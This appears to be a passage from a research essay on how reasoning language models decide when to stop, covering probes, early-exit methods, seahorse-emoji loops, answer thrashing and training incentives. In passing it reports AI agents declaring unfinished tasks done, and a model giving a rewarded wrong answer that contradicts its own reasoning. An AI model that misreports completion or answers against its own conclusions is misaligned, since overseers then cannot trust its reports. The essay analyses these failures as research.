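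A model can be confident in an answer without representing the task as finished. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds signs of eventual success within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after controlling for problem difficulty. The model has done almost no visible work by then, so these signs look more like a forecast of success than a completion signal. Zhang and colleagues' probe provides better evidence of the latter because it can assess an answer the model has already reached.

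Software can use several such signals to end the reasoning early. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one method in which a small neural network reads the activations $h_i$ after reasoning step $i$ and estimates the chance that the current answer is correct:

$$C_i=\mathrm{MLP}(h_i)$$

The software stops the reasoning when $C_i$ passes a threshold. Other methods ask the model for a trial answer and measure how confident it is in that answer, or how widely its probabilities are spread. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) instead has the model judge whether its reasoning so far is enough.

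All these methods add a rule or check that acts on the information. Their success fits disconnection, because the model could have stopped sooner but didn't. But the savings come mainly from reasoning that is too long but not looping. A more direct test would apply the same probes to loops that begin after a correct answer, such as those of Phi-4-reasoning.

### Signals that the model may not use

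A probe can read information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. For example, correct answers may tend to follow steps that agree with one another, and the activations may reflect that agreement because it helps predict the next word. A probe trained to recognize correct answers could learn to use that agreement even if the model has no separate signal for correctness.

This objection is particularly serious for the evidence of disconnection. Under that hypothesis, a completion signal exists but has little effect on stopping, and a probe can't distinguish that signal from a by-product the model never uses. Early exit can't distinguish them either, because the added software acts on the signal whether or not the model does.

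Changing the signal is a better test. Merzouk and colleagues added multiples of their probe's direction to the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The average reply length, normally 227 tokens, ranged from 155 to 283 depending on the sign and size of the multiple. In an earlier layer, a moderate push towards longer replies made 67% of replies reach the 1,024-token limit, and a stronger push made 99.9% reach it. The paper doesn't report whether these replies looped. It also doesn't compare the effect with a push in a random direction, so the result may not be specific to remaining length.

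Researchers could distinguish disconnection from breakdown by finding a signal that changes the end token's probability in ordinary text, then checking the same signal inside a loop. A signal that was still accurate but no longer had enough influence would support disconnection, while one that had become wrong would support breakdown.

When Duan and colleagues told looping models to conclude, most runs ended their reasoning. The models therefore probably hadn't lost all ability to stop, but this doesn't show that they had a completion signal. They could have stopped out of habit, because a text that announces its conclusion usually ends soon afterwards.

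### Conditions that cannot be met

In September 2025, users noticed that chatbots got stuck when asked for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* reported on ChatGPT's "stammering" replies, and SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) tested other models after a 6 September post about the problem. A typical reply gave another emoji, such as a horse or a fish, followed by a retraction and another attempt. This is a semantic loop, although many of the replies eventually ended.

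The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who investigated why models respond as if a seahorse emoji exists, on two possible reasons. Many people in the training data may believe that it exists, or the models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have an emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* passes on Brian Huang's explanation of how the model then produces the wrong emoji. The model's final activations combine "seahorse" and "emoji", but the output layer can choose only from tokens that exist, so it picks something close.

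The model would normally end its reply after producing the requested emoji. Here it produced the wrong one, rejected it and continued, which suggests that it was comparing its output with the request and that the result affected whether it stopped. The evidence is weak, since the model may also have learned from human text that a correction usually leads to another attempt.

Any completion signal the model had may have worked correctly, because the request was still unmet. The model's mistake was to treat the task as possible. In one exchange posted online, Claude 4 tried two wrong emojis and then said that a seahorse emoji didn't seem to exist. When the user asked whether it was sure, it dropped that answer and began guessing again.

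Anthropic describes a different conflict in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Sometimes during training, the model's reasoning switched back and forth between two answers, which the company calls "answer thrashing". In the printed example, the model repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 square centimetres but kept answering 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later claimed that a demon had possessed it.

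The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded 48 because of a wrong label in the data. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but didn't observe this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

This case shows that a model can reach a conclusion and still give an answer that contradicts it. But the conclusion was about the area, not about being finished, and the run did end, with 48 as the final answer. Thrashing makes it more plausible that a model can represent being finished and still not stop, but it doesn't show that this disconnection causes non-termination.

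The system card also describes a feature related to frustration that was active when the model struggled with a difficult problem. In one example, every attempt to evaluate an integral $I$ led back to $I = I$. Such a feature might help a model recognize that it is stuck, which a signal for success can't do. The card doesn't show whether the feature made the model more likely to stop.

### Finishing too early

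A model can also stop too early, even when it has learned the right actions. In the SCAN tests, the transformer trained on outputs of up to 36 actions got every longer output right when the researchers supplied the length, but none when it had to decide where to end. Newman and colleagues found that the networks predicted the end too soon.

Translation models had a similar problem. LSTMs trained on English sentences of up to 15 tokens scored 7.2 BLEU on longer ones. Blocking the end token and cutting each translation at the best length raised the score to 11.8. Some of that gain comes from choosing the best-scoring length, which no real system could do.

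Agents make this mistake too. In *CANDID*, both higher step caps and help with leaving loops led agents to declare more unfinished tasks done.

Habit can explain both kinds of error. If closing cues make a model stop, a confident summary can end an unfinished task, and a repetitive text without such cues can continue after the task is done. The other hypotheses can also explain both errors, since a completion signal could be wrong in either direction. Simply making the end token more likely would reduce loops but cause more early endings. To reduce both errors, the model would have to distinguish finished tasks from unfinished ones more reliably.

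In tests of its ability to do AI research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. Some of these tests reward faster code, so there is often something left to improve. The right time to stop may then be when further changes are no longer worth the risk, which is harder to recognize than a correct answer.

### What training rewards

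A designer usually wants the model to stop when the task is done or cannot be done. Next-token training doesn't reward this directly. It teaches the model to predict where the author stopped, whatever the reason. In a document of 1,000 tokens including the end token, the end token is the right prediction only once. Training on good replies brings the model's stopping points closer to the ones the designer wants, but a model that sees few examples of justified giving up has little chance to learn when it should.

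Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can discourage giving up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in another 10,000 tokens, continuing is worth 0.02 points on average and giving up is worth 0. A penalty of 0.00001 points per token would subtract 0.1 points over those 10,000 tokens, so giving up would be better. But the same penalty could make the model give up on problems it would have solved with more time.

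If the grader accepts only a number, a model that correctly reports that a problem has no solution gets no reward. A developer could fix this by including impossible problems in training and rewarding justified refusals. The training would also need solvable problems that look similar, or the model might learn to give up whenever a problem looks difficult.

### Loops and goals

A model can loop without pursuing a goal, so 254 identical calls from an agent are not in themselves evidence that it is pursuing one. GPT-2 looped when it was continuing web pages, with no task to complete. Repetition can also reinforce itself when it achieves nothing, since repeating a string of random tokens makes the string more probable.

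It would be better evidence of goal pursuit if the model changed its method when one failed and stopped once it reached the result, whichever method worked. An agent that repeats an identical failed call does neither. The seahorse replies come closer, because the model rejects each wrong emoji and tries another, but a model imitating people who correct themselves could produce the same text.

The objection doesn't refute any of the three hypotheses, because a model can have a completion signal without having a goal in any strong sense. Dräger's small networks represent how much they have left to copy, and this determines when they stop, but there is little reason to say they want to finish. A loop also doesn't show that a model has no goals, since a system that pursues a goal in ordinary conditions could still get stuck in repetitive text.
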